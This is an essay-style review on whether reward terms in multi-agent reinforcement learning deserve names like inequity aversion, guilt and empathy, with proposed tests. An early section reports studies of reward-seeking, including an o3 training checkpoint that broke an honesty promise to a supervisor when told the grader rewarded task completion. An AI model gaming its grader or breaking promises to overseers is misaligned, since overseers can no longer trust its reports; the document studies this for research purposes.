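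Their early experiments described the preference of only one party, which left the results ambiguous. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents in which European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer. Similarly, an agent in Harvest might infer from a neighbour's earnings that there are plenty of apples. The researchers removed the ambiguity by giving the two parties opposing preferences.

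They also tested the method on models whose motives they already knew, having trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They used European law as a control because it has little bearing on how most models write code.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise differed between the two conditions by a factor of about 68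 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is discriminant evidence, because a model that had only become more responsive to documents should have changed both kinds of choice.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

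The same design would work for an inequity term, and it would take less work because an experimenter can edit an agent's display without inventing documents. The experimenter should test "clean when ahead" against each rival motive separately. Comparing displays of (2, 0) and (10, 14) would distinguish it from "clean after eating", and comparing (16, 12) and (2, 4) would distinguish it from "clean when others have little". Only an agent that responds to being ahead should clean more at the first display in both pairs. Agents trained with a plain tax on their own eating, or a plain bonus for others' earnings, could serve as the known cases.

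### When training favours reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is an alternative explanation for behaviour attributed to any named trait. A reward-seeking agent would keep payoffs equal only where it believed that a grader penalised gaps. It would look averse to inequity throughout training, and more training on the same penalty might only teach it more about the grader.

Most agents in apple games are probably too simple to pursue reward itself. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, and a small network trained on only one game would gain little from representing a grader. The risk is greater with language models, which already have a concept of graders and are trained on many kinds of task.

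*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should win out over behaviours that earn reward without aiming for it. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose an agent divides a fixed amount of training equally among 100 games. A trick that works in only one game gets a hundredth of the practice, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can get practice in all of them. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is rare at first.

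A toy model can't show how much diversity a real system would need. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines the broader question of why some traits become more common during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. A similar measurement for an inequity term could show whether the penalty was making comparison more common or reinforcing some other habit that earned the same reward.

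Training on many different games is a natural way to give an agent an aversion that carries over to new ones, but that variety may make a capable agent more likely to learn a general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards. Good results across many games would then be weaker evidence for the psychological name than they seem.

The two-document method could check for this. One copy of an inequity-trained language model would learn that graders penalise gaps and users want the largest total, and another copy would learn the reverse. A reward-seeking model should split payoffs equally only in the first copy, and a model that follows its users only in the second. A model with its own aversion to inequity should split equally in both, but so would one with a fixed habit of splitting equally. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least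 about as plausible, so the documents would have to cover more than one account of what the model might be pursuing.

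## Do guilt, empathy and social influence rewards deserve their names?

Researchers can check other named reward terms the same way they check inequity aversion. They work out what the formula responds to, then look for a situation where the theory of the trait and a simpler explanation predict different choices.

### Guilt from a happiness rating

In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah based the weight of a guilt penalty on human data instead of setting it by hand. In the data, 40 people repeatedly chose between a safe sum and a lottery with a 50% chance each of a high or low prize. In Solo rounds, the choice affected only the person making it. In Social rounds it also affected a partner, and in Partner rounds the partner chose for both. When someone chose the lottery for both players, each player got a separate draw. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0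 to 100.

Mehta and Shah estimated how much happiness changed after each kind of outcome. They defined the guilt weight as the extra drop in happiness when a partner's bad outcome followed the participant's choice rather than the partner's own, and estimated it at 1.118.

They then trained pairs of agents on a similar game. When the deciding agent takes the lottery, its reward is proportional to

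$$r_d - w\,\max(0,\; EV - r_p),$$

where $r_d$ and $r_p$ are the decider's and the partner's prizes, $EV$ is the lottery's average prize and $w$ is the guilt weight. The decider therefore pays a penalty if it gambles and its partner gets the low prize.

| Weight | Where it came from | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selfish agents | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | Chosen by hand | 0.150 |
| 1 | Chosen by hand | 0.398 |
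| 1.118 | Human happiness ratings | 0.459 |
| | People in Social rounds | 0.484 |

The weight from the human data gave the closest match, but its standard error is 7.39 (one-sided p = 0.44). A 95% interval would run from about −13 to 16, which includes every weight in the table and also negative weights, which would reward an agent for its partner's bad luck. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They trained each condition with only one random seed, so the difference between 0.398 and 0.459 could be partly due to chance.

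A more basic problem is that the weight has different units in the human data and the reward formula. In the data it is happiness points per bad outcome, but in the formula it multiplies the size of the partner's shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have gambled almost as often as the selfish ones. The close match therefore depends on the rating scale, which is unrelated to guilt.

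Mehta and Shah call the weight "neurally calibrated" because an earlier imaging analysis linked this difference in happiness to the left anterior insula, a brain region. Their own calculation uses only the behavioural records.

### Guilt or caution?

The agents' safe choices could also reflect caution. Let $h$ be the distance from the lottery's average prize to its low prize. The partner gets the low prize half the time, so gambling carries an average penalty of $wh/2$, and the decider should gamble only if

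$$EV - \tfrac{1}{2}wh > \text{safe sum}.$$

With a typical $h$ of 15 and a weight of 1.118, the lottery's average prize must exceed the safe sum by about 8.4. The partner no longer appears in this condition, so an agent playing alone that disliked widely spread prizes could follow the same rule.

Training agents in a Solo condition would help to separate the two motives, but Mehta and Shah did not do this. Removing the partner after training would not be enough, because the agents observe only the safe sum, the two prizes and whose turn it is to decide, so they could not tell that the partner had gone.

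In the original game, both players face the same lottery, so guilt and caution about one's own prizes always lead to the same behavior. A better test would give the players different lotteries and show both to the deciding agent. If only the partner's prizes are far apart, an agent that follows the guilt formula should become more careful, while an agent that is cautious about its own prizes should not. The predictions are reversed if only the deciding agent's prizes are far apart.

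The human baseline has a similar weakness. Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, report the same lottery task with two groups. The first group, of 40 people, took the lottery slightly more often when choosing only for themselves, but the second, of 44 people in a brain scanner, showed no detectable difference (p = 0.82). People's safe choices in Social rounds may therefore be mostly ordinary caution. If so, an agent could match them without anything resembling guilt.

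Participants' happiness ratings are better evidence of guilt than their choices. In both groups, participants were less happy after a partner's low prize if they had made the choice themselves, though Gädeke and colleagues did not ask which emotion they felt. A model of happiness that included who had chosen also fitted somewhat better than a "guilt-envy" model based on the gaps between the players' prizes. This is a reason to be wary of calling a dislike of being ahead "guilt", as Hughes and colleagues did. But agents don't give happiness ratings, so researchers can compare them with people only on choices, where this task provides little evidence of guilt.

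### Letting somebody down

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, define guilt by what the other person expected. If player $j$ expected a payoff of $E_j$ before the game and gets $m_j$, then $j$ is let down by

$$D_j = \max(0,\; E_j - m_j).$$

Player $i$ feels guilty only about the part of this that $i$ could have prevented, written $G_{ij}$, and has the utility

$$U_i = m_i - \theta_{ij}\, G_{ij},$$

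where $\theta_{ij}$ is $i$'s sensitivity to guilt towards $j$. They call this simple guilt. They also define guilt from blame, in which people care about how much others think they meant to let them down.

Simple guilt and guilt from blame can lead to different behaviour. In one example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal it. If their guilt sensitivity is between 1 and 2, simple guilt can stop both from stealing, because a lone thief gains $2 and lets Cleo down by $2. Guilt from blame can't stop both, because Cleo wouldn't know who took her money. At least one of them could expect no more than half the blame, and would steal.

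A small change to another of their examples gives a test for agents. Ann chooses for Bob between a safe $2 and a lottery that pays $0 or $12 with equal probability. Her own payoff is the same either way.

If Bob expects Ann to choose the lottery, he expects $6 on average. If she does choose it, she lets him down by $6 half the time, or $3 on average. If she chooses the safe $2, she always lets him down by $4, so she should gamble. If Bob instead expects the safe $2, she lets him down by $1 on average with the lottery and not at all with the safe $2, so she should play safe. Ann's best choice changes with Bob's expectation, even though the payoffs stay the same.

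An agent trained with the formula in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* would play safe in both cases. Its average penalty for gambling is $3w$ whatever Bob expects, and it never gets a penalty for playing safe. Ordinary caution wouldn't respond to Bob's expectation either, so a choice that changed with his expectation would be good evidence of guilt in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's sense.

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues built a reward term much closer to this theory. Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and what the partner thinks the agent itself will do. From these it calculates the reward the partner expects, $\phi_j$, and subtracts $\theta\max(0,\, \phi_j - r_j)$ from its own reward.

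They tested the term in the Stag Hunt. In one version, two players get 40 each if both hunt a stag and 20 each if both trap hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 30. Without the guilt term, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so a pair can get stuck trapping hares.

Suppose an agent thinks its partner expects a reward of 28, and the partner traps hares. If the agent also traps hares, it gets 20 and the partner gets 8 less than expected. If the agent hunts the stag alone, it gets nothing and the partner gets 30. With guilt sensitivity $\theta$, the agent should hunt the stag if $20 - 8\theta$ is below 0, which happens when $\theta$ is above 2.5. Nguyen and colleagues set $\theta$ to 200 in this experiment. An agent with that sensitivity would give up 200 to spare its partner a shortfall of 1, which is hard to recognise as human guilt.

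They also trained agents that had the guilt penalty but never updated their estimate of what the partner thought of them. These agents cooperated less, especially when they started out unlikely to cooperate. The comparison works rather like a placebo term, because it keeps the penalty but removes some of the information that makes the penalty about guilt. This is better evidence for the name than a match with one human percentage, but it concerns what produced the behaviour in training. Showing that a trained agent responds to its partner's expectations would still require a version of Ann's choice.

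### Empathy by imagining oneself in another's place

Mohamed and colleagues divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which means working out how somebody else is doing, and motivational empathy, which means caring about it and wanting to help. They point out that the usual social reward terms supply only the motivational part, because the program directly gives each agent the others' rewards.

Their agents have to estimate those rewards. Each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to what another agent $j$ observed and did:

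$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j,\, a_j,\, o_j').$$

An agent that has eaten apples can therefore estimate that another agent eating an apple has just earned a reward of about 1. These estimates go into a smoothed reward, which replaces the true reward in the social term. This resembles a theory in psychology that people understand others by imagining themselves in their situation.

In the version of the "empathetic influence" term shown below, the estimates change how strongly each action is reinforced but leave the reward itself unchanged. An action gets extra credit when the other agents then do better than the agent's model expected. The table gives the group's total reward, with the poorest agent's reward in brackets.

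| Game | No social term | Others' true rewards | Estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3 (−0.3) | 17 (−1) | 15.7 (−1) |
| Cleanup | 248 (5) | 1,530 (0) | 1,286 (83) |
| Harvest | 211 (28) | 657 (0.6) | 416 (8.5) |

The agents cooperated in all three games without being told the others' rewards. In Cleanup and Harvest, the poorest agent also ended up with more than it did when agents were told those rewards. This fairer division came from where the estimates entered the learning process, not from empathy. When the researchers put the same kind of estimates into the reward in Cleanup, the group collected 1,512 apples and the poorest agent got none.

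Mohamed and colleagues also use "empathetic influence" for the motivational part alone, in agents that receive the true rewards and have nothing to estimate. Even the agents that do estimate rewards do so only during training. Once trained, each policy chooses actions from its own observation and doesn't need the reward model, so an agent may clean because the river is dirty, without judging how the other agents are doing.

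The theory about imagining oneself in another's place makes a distinctive prediction. People who do this tend to assume that others share their tastes, and an agent that judges others by its own rewards should make the same mistake. The Cleanup groups in which two agents got double value from apples could have revealed this mistake, because agents that estimate others' rewards can't detect the difference, unlike agents given the true rewards.

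But neither kind of agent acted on the difference, so Mohamed and colleagues leave the question open. Estimating was still useful, since with the benevolent term the poorest agent got 101 when agents estimated rewards, compared with 1 when they had the true rewards.

A sharper test would use agents that are rewarded for different things. Suppose one agent earns reward from apples and its neighbour only from berries. The first agent would leave berries for its neighbour if it understood what the neighbour needs, but would leave apples if it only projected its own tastes. Mohamed and colleagues say that an agent's model of its own reward can't capture rewards that others get from different events. They suggest correcting the model by observing what others do, which would bring it closer to what people usually mean by empathy.

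### Is influence a quantity or a virtue?

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what other agents do. At each step the program asks how another agent would have behaved if the first had acted differently. The influence of agent $k$ on agent $j$ is

$$c^k = D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big].$$

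The first distribution gives the probabilities of $j$'s possible actions after what $k$ actually did. The second is the average over everything $k$ might have done instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the first is from the second and is 0 if they are the same. With several other agents, the program adds up the influence on each.

Suppose agent $j$ goes to the apple field with probability 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if $k$ stays still, and $k$ does each half the time. On average, $j$ goes to the field with probability 0.5. When $k$ moves, its influence is

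$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

If $k$'s movement frightened $j$ away from the field instead, so that the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, the influence would still be 0.37. The formula measures how much $j$'s behaviour depends on $k$, not whether $j$ benefits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same point in contrasting this reward with its own method. Jaques and colleagues also accept that an agent could influence others in a non-cooperative way.

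In their experiments, the influence reward helped groups collect more in both Cleanup and Harvest than groups whose agents could see one another's actions but had no such reward. In one Cleanup group, the influencing agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signaled to an agent with a different view of the map that an apple was nearby.

The researchers also let agents send symbols to one another, and rewarded them for messages that changed what the listeners did. The listeners' actions earned only the ordinary game reward, so they had no reason to respond to useless messages. Across 100 training runs with different settings, the more messages influenced an agent, the more it tended to earn (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). This suggests that the messages carried useful information. The result doesn't show that influence through actions is equally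 harmless, because an agent can ignore a symbol but not another agent that blocks its path.

"Social influence" is therefore a fair name for the quantity in the formula. A researcher can check whether a trained agent influences others by changing its action and seeing whether their next actions change. Testing the agent with new partners would show whether it can influence others in general or has only learned a code shared with its training group.

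If readers take "social influence" to mean leadership or helpfulness, the name needs another test. Researchers could build a game in which an agent changes others' behaviour more by scaring them away than by guiding them to food. The formula would then favour scaring them.

### A trait that psychologists already measure

Social value orientation describes how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) turned it into a reward term that works like Demir and colleagues' penalty on angles. The angle is 0 degrees when the agent gets all the reward and 90 when the others do. McKee and colleagues set the target angle to 0 degrees for individualist agents, 45 for prosocial agents and 90 for altruists.

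The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and looked closely at one successful, mixed population in each of two games. In Cleanup, agents with higher target angles cleaned more of the river and more often began cleaning while apples were still in view. In a version of Harvest, they kept further away from other agents and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. The agents' actual angles also rose with their targets. This is useful convergent evidence because the researchers varied the target incrementally and several behaviours changed with it.

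The formula fits the trait less well. It depends only on the ratio of rewards, so an altruist with nothing is just as close to its target when the others get 1 each as when they get 100. The added term is also higher when the agent gets 1 and the others get 4 than when everyone gets 5, and people would hardly call it altruistic to favor an outcome that leaves everyone worse off.

Mohamed and colleagues also use the name "social value orientation" for a weighted sum of the agent's own outcome and the others' average. If the agent's own payoff is listed first, the weighted sum at 45 degrees favours (6, 10) over (5, 5) because both numbers are higher, while the angle term favours (5, 5). A reader who knows only that an agent has a social value orientation of 45 degrees can't tell which pair of payoffs its reward term favours.

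Psychologists can measure social value orientation in people by asking them to choose between ways of dividing money and inferring an angle from their choices. This method comes from *Measuring social value orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011), which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) cites. The missing test is to give trained agents the same kind of choices, in a form they can see and act on. If the name fits, the angle inferred from an agent's choices should rise with the target angle it had in training. Because the questions already exist, researchers would also have less freedom to design a test that suited their agents.

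### How far each name goes beyond its formula

| Name | What the formula responds to | What the name adds |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | How much others' actions depend on the agent's | Little, unless readers assume that the influence is helpful |
| Social value orientation (angle version) | The ratio of others' rewards to the agent's own | A preference that carries over to new choices |
| Empathetic influence | The others' average reward | An understanding of how others are doing |
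| Guilt, in Nguyen and colleagues' version | A shortfall from what the partner seems to expect | A feeling of having done wrong |
| Guilt, in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* | A partner's low prize after a gamble | The same feeling, and a concern for what the partner expected |

The name "social influence" adds the least, but this is partly because it predicts so little. We can't tell from an agent's influence on others whether it will share food with them or chase them away. "Social value orientation" predicts more, and the human measure makes a wrong prediction relatively easy to find.

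"Empathy" is harder to define because researchers use the word for different calculations. Jaques and colleagues suggest that agents could develop a form of it by simulating how their actions affect another agent's expected future reward. An agent could do this well but be unable to judge how a stranger is doing when its own actions don't affect the stranger. Another agent could have only the second ability. Researchers who use the word need to specify which ability they mean before anyone can test for it.

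## Can a name be defended as functional or as-if?

Researchers who use a psychological name without running such tests can still defend it in four ways. They can say that the name is a technical label that experts understand, that the agent only acts as if it had the trait, that attributing the trait helps people predict the agent, or that anything that plays the trait's causal role has the trait.

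### A label for experts

Physicists say that quarks have "colour" without meaning that they look red. "Inequity aversion" could work the same way, as shorthand for a formula that readers in the field check in the paper. LaCroix and colleagues criticise such language, but they quote another critic, Rehak, who accepts that these terms do no harm when AI specialists use them among themselves.

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, also accept many borrowed words. "Memory" has separate histories in computing and psychology, so people are unlikely to confuse its two senses, and "learning" is broad enough to cover machines. They ask for more care with "rich" psychological terms such as perception, agency and theory of mind (attributing mental states to others), because cognitive scientists still disagree about when these apply even to animals. Inequity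 aversion isn't one of their examples, but the dispute over capuchins suggests it belongs in this group.

Shevlin and Halina's main concern is that different fields will misunderstand each other. Psychologists who tested chimpanzees for theory of mind realised that an animal could pass by following a rule about behaviour, such as expecting others to choose the container they had seen someone put food into. Forty years later, AI researchers built ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict simple agents by observing them. It passed a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can predict the actions of someone with a mistaken belief. Psychologists would call what ToMnet does behaviour reading, not theory of mind. Shevlin and Halina still consider ToMnet a success, partly because its designers drew on the earlier research. It also showed that behaviour reading alone is enough to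 pass traditional tests.

Whether experts misread a name therefore depends on their field. A machine-learning researcher may take "inequity aversion" to mean a formula, while an economist will expect the agent to refuse low offers. Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand how people cooperate, so their intended readers should include economists and psychologists.

Shevlin and Halina's second concern is that rich terms carry moral and legal implications. This applies more to "guilt" than to "inequity aversion", since a guilty agent sounds like one that did something wrong and knows it.

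A label also has to be used consistently. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, compares the purely verbal part of a theory to a filing system, which needs clear categories and little doubt about where each item goes. Researchers have used "inequity aversion" inconsistently, applying it to a penalty on smoothed rewards, to an earlier formula that multiplies smoothed rewards by current ones, and to agents with an alpha of 0. Printing the formula and the weights beside the label removes most of this ambiguity.

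LaCroix and colleagues doubt that disclaimers are enough. The paper that popularised "chain of thought", a method in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, left open whether the model was actually reasoning. But its title says the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues argue that researchers who choose a familiar word over a new one are responsible for misreadings they could have foreseen. That seems right for words that reach the headlines, but the names of reward terms rarely do. The argument also rests mostly on examples, and they don't measure what readers come to believe.

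An experiment could test whether an as-if name misleads readers. One group of researchers would see the formula under the name "inequity aversion", another would see the same formula under an arbitrary label, and both would predict what a trained agent would do with a low offer. If the predictions don't differ, the name is harmless for those readers. The experiment doesn't need a trained agent, because the as-if defence makes no claim about one. For the same reason, a researcher who relies on this defence can't say that agents cooperate because they are averse to inequity.

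### Acting as if

Friedman gives the example of leaves on a tree, which are positioned as if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, knew the relevant physics and could move to any free spot. Leaves can do none of this, but the hypothesis still predicts that they will usually be denser on the south side. He also describes an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he could work out the angles from complicated formulas. In both cases, Friedman thinks the hypothesis should be judged only by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

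A researcher could similarly claim that an agent chooses as if it were maximising Fehr and Schmidt's formula. This claim doesn't depend on whether the network computes who has more, let alone whether it has any aversion to inequality. Economists often use the formula this way to describe people, so it is reasonable to ask why agents should face a stricter standard.

Friedman's own standard is fairly strict, though. One requirement is that a hypothesis include the circumstances in which it works. The formula for falling bodies predicts that an object dropped near the ground falls about 64 feet in two seconds, which is very close for a compact ball dropped from a roof but far off for a feather. An as-if claim about an agent might say that the reward formula predicts its choices in two-player games where it can see both payoffs and the gap is at most 10.

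The hypothesis must also predict better than its rivals. Suppose Fehr and Schmidt's formula correctly predicts 85 of an agent's next 100 choices, while the rule "take the more even split" correctly predicts 90. By Friedman's standard, the simpler rule is better, even though the formula predicts most of the choices.

Finally, the predictions have to concern facts the researcher did not already know, so the training game is a poor place to test them.

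Friedman prefers another explanation of the leaves, that they grow better in sunlight, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. Turning a potted plant would help distinguish the two explanations. Leaves that could move at will would rearrange themselves at once, whereas leaves that only grow better in the light would stay in the wrong place for a while. A transfer test similarly helps distinguish between explanations of an agent's behavior.

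*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) recounts three replies to Friedman by Samuelson, Wong and Hausman. Samuelson argued that if some of a theory's assumptions are false, the predictions that depend on them need not be true. Wong objected that predictions alone do not explain why something happens. Hausman's reply is the most useful for trained agents. Hausman compares a theory to a used car. A good car drives safely and comfortably, but that doesn't make a test drive the only check worth making. Because buyers can't try the car on every future journey, they also look under the bonnet to learn how it might perform on journeys they haven't made.

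People want a psychological name to be useful in games that nobody has built yet. Editing the earnings that an agent sees, or examining its network, is a way to investigate how it works internally.

Friedman's essay may also be a weaker authority than its admirers suppose. Mäki, in *Rereading and rewriting F53 as a realist statement*, finds it ambiguous and inconsistent enough to support several positions. Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, argues that opponents could have used Friedman's own rules against his critique of the Phillips curve, the supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

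Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, extend the complaint to formulas like Fehr and Schmidt's. They think utility functions for social preferences almost surely misdescribe what goes on in people's minds. If they are right, it is unfair to fault an agent for not computing the formula, since people don't compute it either. But then we can infer little about the psychology of a person or a network from a good fit between the formula and their choices.

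The as-if defence also supports a weaker claim than the name usually implies. We don't conclude from the billiard player's shots that he is good at mathematics. Similarly, there could be good evidence that an agent acts as if it were averse to inequity in games of this kind, but not that it is inequity-averse.

### Attributing a point of view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one looks at the system's parts and the laws they obey. From the design stance, one asks what the system is for. From the intentional stance, one attributes beliefs and desires to it and works out what it would do if it acted on them. Jessica Hullman uses these stances in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find* to discuss how people talk about AI.

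In practice, we can't predict a trained network's next move by tracing every calculation. It is easier to take the design stance and predict that the agent will avoid being ahead, because training reduced a penalty for being ahead. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that the agent sees it has more than its neighbour, dislikes this, and will therefore share. If that prediction keeps coming true, objecting to the word "dislikes" seems pedantic.

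Some writers think people can't do without psychological terms for machines. Hullman quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who predicted in 1983 that people would need mental terms to understand many machines long before those machines matched human abilities. The philosopher Keith Frankish calls the intentional stance the only interesting way to interact with a large language model. Hagendorff and colleagues add that psychological terms can improve an explanation even if no specific part of the network corresponds to them. The same is true of people, whose mental states don't correspond neatly to sets of neurons. This is a good answer to those who would reject a psychological term until someone finds a matching circuit.

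But in the training game, we can already predict from the design stance that the agent will reduce its penalty. Attributing a dislike of being ahead adds something only where we couldn't make the same prediction from knowing about the training. Suppose a researcher trains an agent in Cleanup, then puts it in Dictate with learning switched off and no penalty. We can't tell much from its training history about whether it will press the button that gives its apples away. If it dislikes being ahead, it should press, so the intentional stance gives us a useful prediction here, though one that could be wrong.

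The stance also doesn't settle how much to attribute. Frankish thinks a single desire, to play the game of human-like chat, is enough to predict what a language model says, without adding a wish to communicate. The same reasoning applies to an agent in Cleanup. If "it wants the river clean" predicts its behaviour as well as "it dislikes being ahead", the second attribution isn't justified.

Frankish also points out that people's other behaviour backs up what they say much more than a language model's does. A model that calls an offer unfair has so far only produced a sentence that people often produce in that situation. The evidence would be more convincing if the model also turned down the offer even though this left it worse off, including in games unlike the well-known experiments.

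Jessica Hullman worries that people are bad at noticing when they slip from reasoning as if something were true to believing that it is. The as-if stance works in McCarthy's example of saying that a dog wants to go out, because listeners know what to expect from the dog and don't conclude that it has thoughts about its own desires. People have had a long time to learn what "wants" means for dogs, but nobody has that experience with agents trained on an inequity penalty, so researchers would have to write down what they expect from them.

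### Playing the causal role

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role: what brings it about, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a clock can run on springs, quartz or falling weights, because what it does makes it a clock. If the same is true of inequity aversion, an agent could have it without neurons, feelings or any ancestor in common with humans. This is the boldest of the four defences, because anyone who uses it is claiming that the agent has the trait, not just that it acts as if it does.

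Whether the name fits then depends on how someone describes the role. When two water tanks are joined by a pipe, water flows from the fuller tank to the other until the levels match, so a difference causes a change that removes it. If that were the whole role, the tanks would be averse to inequity. At the other extreme, a role that included human anger and a racing pulse would exclude every machine by definition.

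The human evidence suggests something in between. A review by Fehr and Charness (2024) covers how merit, luck and concern for equal opportunity affect people's preferences about distribution. An agent that reacts only to differences in earnings would fill part of this role. The functionalist can reply that a partial match is enough, but then has to say which part matters and why the tanks don't qualify. Writing down the causes, effects and connections between them produces a nomological network.

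Correct choices aren't sufficient evidence either. The role requires that unequal earnings cause the choices, so researchers also have to edit the earnings the agent sees. Access to the network helps with this. But as Shevlin and Halina point out, scientists still dispute the mechanisms behind many psychological capacities in adult humans, so knowing how a machine arrives at its answer doesn't establish that the human word applies.

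| Defence | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical label | Readers take the name to mean the formula | Readers predict the same behaviour under an arbitrary label |
| As-if claim | The formula predicts choices in a stated range of situations | Transfer tests in that range, with better results than rival formulas |
| Intentional stance | Attributing the dislike predicts more than knowing the training does | Transfer tests where the two give different predictions |
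| Functionalism | Something in the trained policy plays the trait's causal role | Transfer tests, plus changes to what the agent sees of others' earnings |

Suppose an agent shares in Cleanup but accepts every lopsided split in new games, although it understands the controls and can see the payoffs. The as-if claim would then apply only to Cleanup, and the other two claims about the agent would lose most of their support. The name could still be used as a label, because a researcher who uses it only to refer to the formula has not predicted anything about new games.

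### Is the human yardstick fair?

A critic could object that these tests are too demanding for machines, or that they measure the wrong thing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without revalidating the test for models.

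One of their examples shows how a score can mislead. Personality questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some questions, so that agreeing lowers the score. If a model answers 4 to everything and half of the questions are reversed, its answers to the reversed questions count as 2 and its average is 3. In one human sample, the average scores for different traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks normal although it ignored the questions. An agent that always presses the left button could look normal in a sharing game for a similar reason. If the equal split is on the left half the time, the agent will choose it half the time, which might match the human average.

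Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check *measurement invariance*, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. In a simple model, the score on question $i$ is

$$X_i = a_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the question reflects it, $a_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. For scores to be comparable, these relations have to be the same for people and machines. Suppose that refusing low offers strongly reflects inequity aversion in people but mostly reflects slow button-pressing in agents. Equal refusal rates would then not mean equal aversion. Researchers would also have to decide what the population of agents is. Separately trained agents with a range of weights seem a sensible choice.

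Sühr and colleagues would rather develop constructs for machines from the ways machines differ. Some human traits may be meaningless for a language model, and some useful machine traits may have no human counterpart. This fits Shevlin and Halina's third reason for care, that familiar words may cause researchers to overlook something new. Psychologists coined "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning" when ordinary language had no good term, and AI researchers could do the same.

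This is a strong objection to copying human tests, but it doesn't justify using human names, as Sühr and colleagues recognise. They consider defining "machine intelligence" as the amount of computation used to train a model. The definition would be clear, but they warn that it could be highly misleading because readers already have expectations about intelligence. They write that a claim about a trait with an obvious human analogue has to make sense within the nomological networks established for humans. Freiesleben's case for using such networks therefore withstands the objection, at least for human names.

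The name "inequity aversion" gives readers reason to expect from an agent some of what they would expect from an inequity-averse person. The agent doesn't have to read a questionnaire or pass tests that people fail. Researchers who think readers' expectations would still be unfair to the agent can choose another name.

### What a neutral name would cost

One candidate is "payoff-difference penalty", which describes what the formula responds to without suggesting that the agent cares about effort, intentions or fairness. It is also easy to split into a "penalty for earning less" and a "penalty for earning more", so a paper that sets alpha to 0 would have to report that it used only one of them. An arbitrary label such as McDermott's G0034 would be even safer, but its meaning would be hard to remember.

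Dropping the economic name would mainly mean losing a source of ideas. The name points researchers to decades of experiments, and the button games of Hughes and colleagues came from that literature. LaCroix and colleagues accept that borrowed terms can be productive. Psychologists' work on reinforcement influenced learning algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain the activity of dopamine neurons. Renaming every term along the way might have slowed that exchange.

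Plain descriptions can also be wrong. In a table of literal replacements for researchers who talk to the public, LaCroix and colleagues translate "hallucination" as output that diverges from the training distribution. But elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a made-up citation is a statistically likely sequence given that distribution. "Payoff-difference penalty" is also slightly inaccurate, because the version that Hughes and colleagues used compares smoothed rewards rather than final payoffs.

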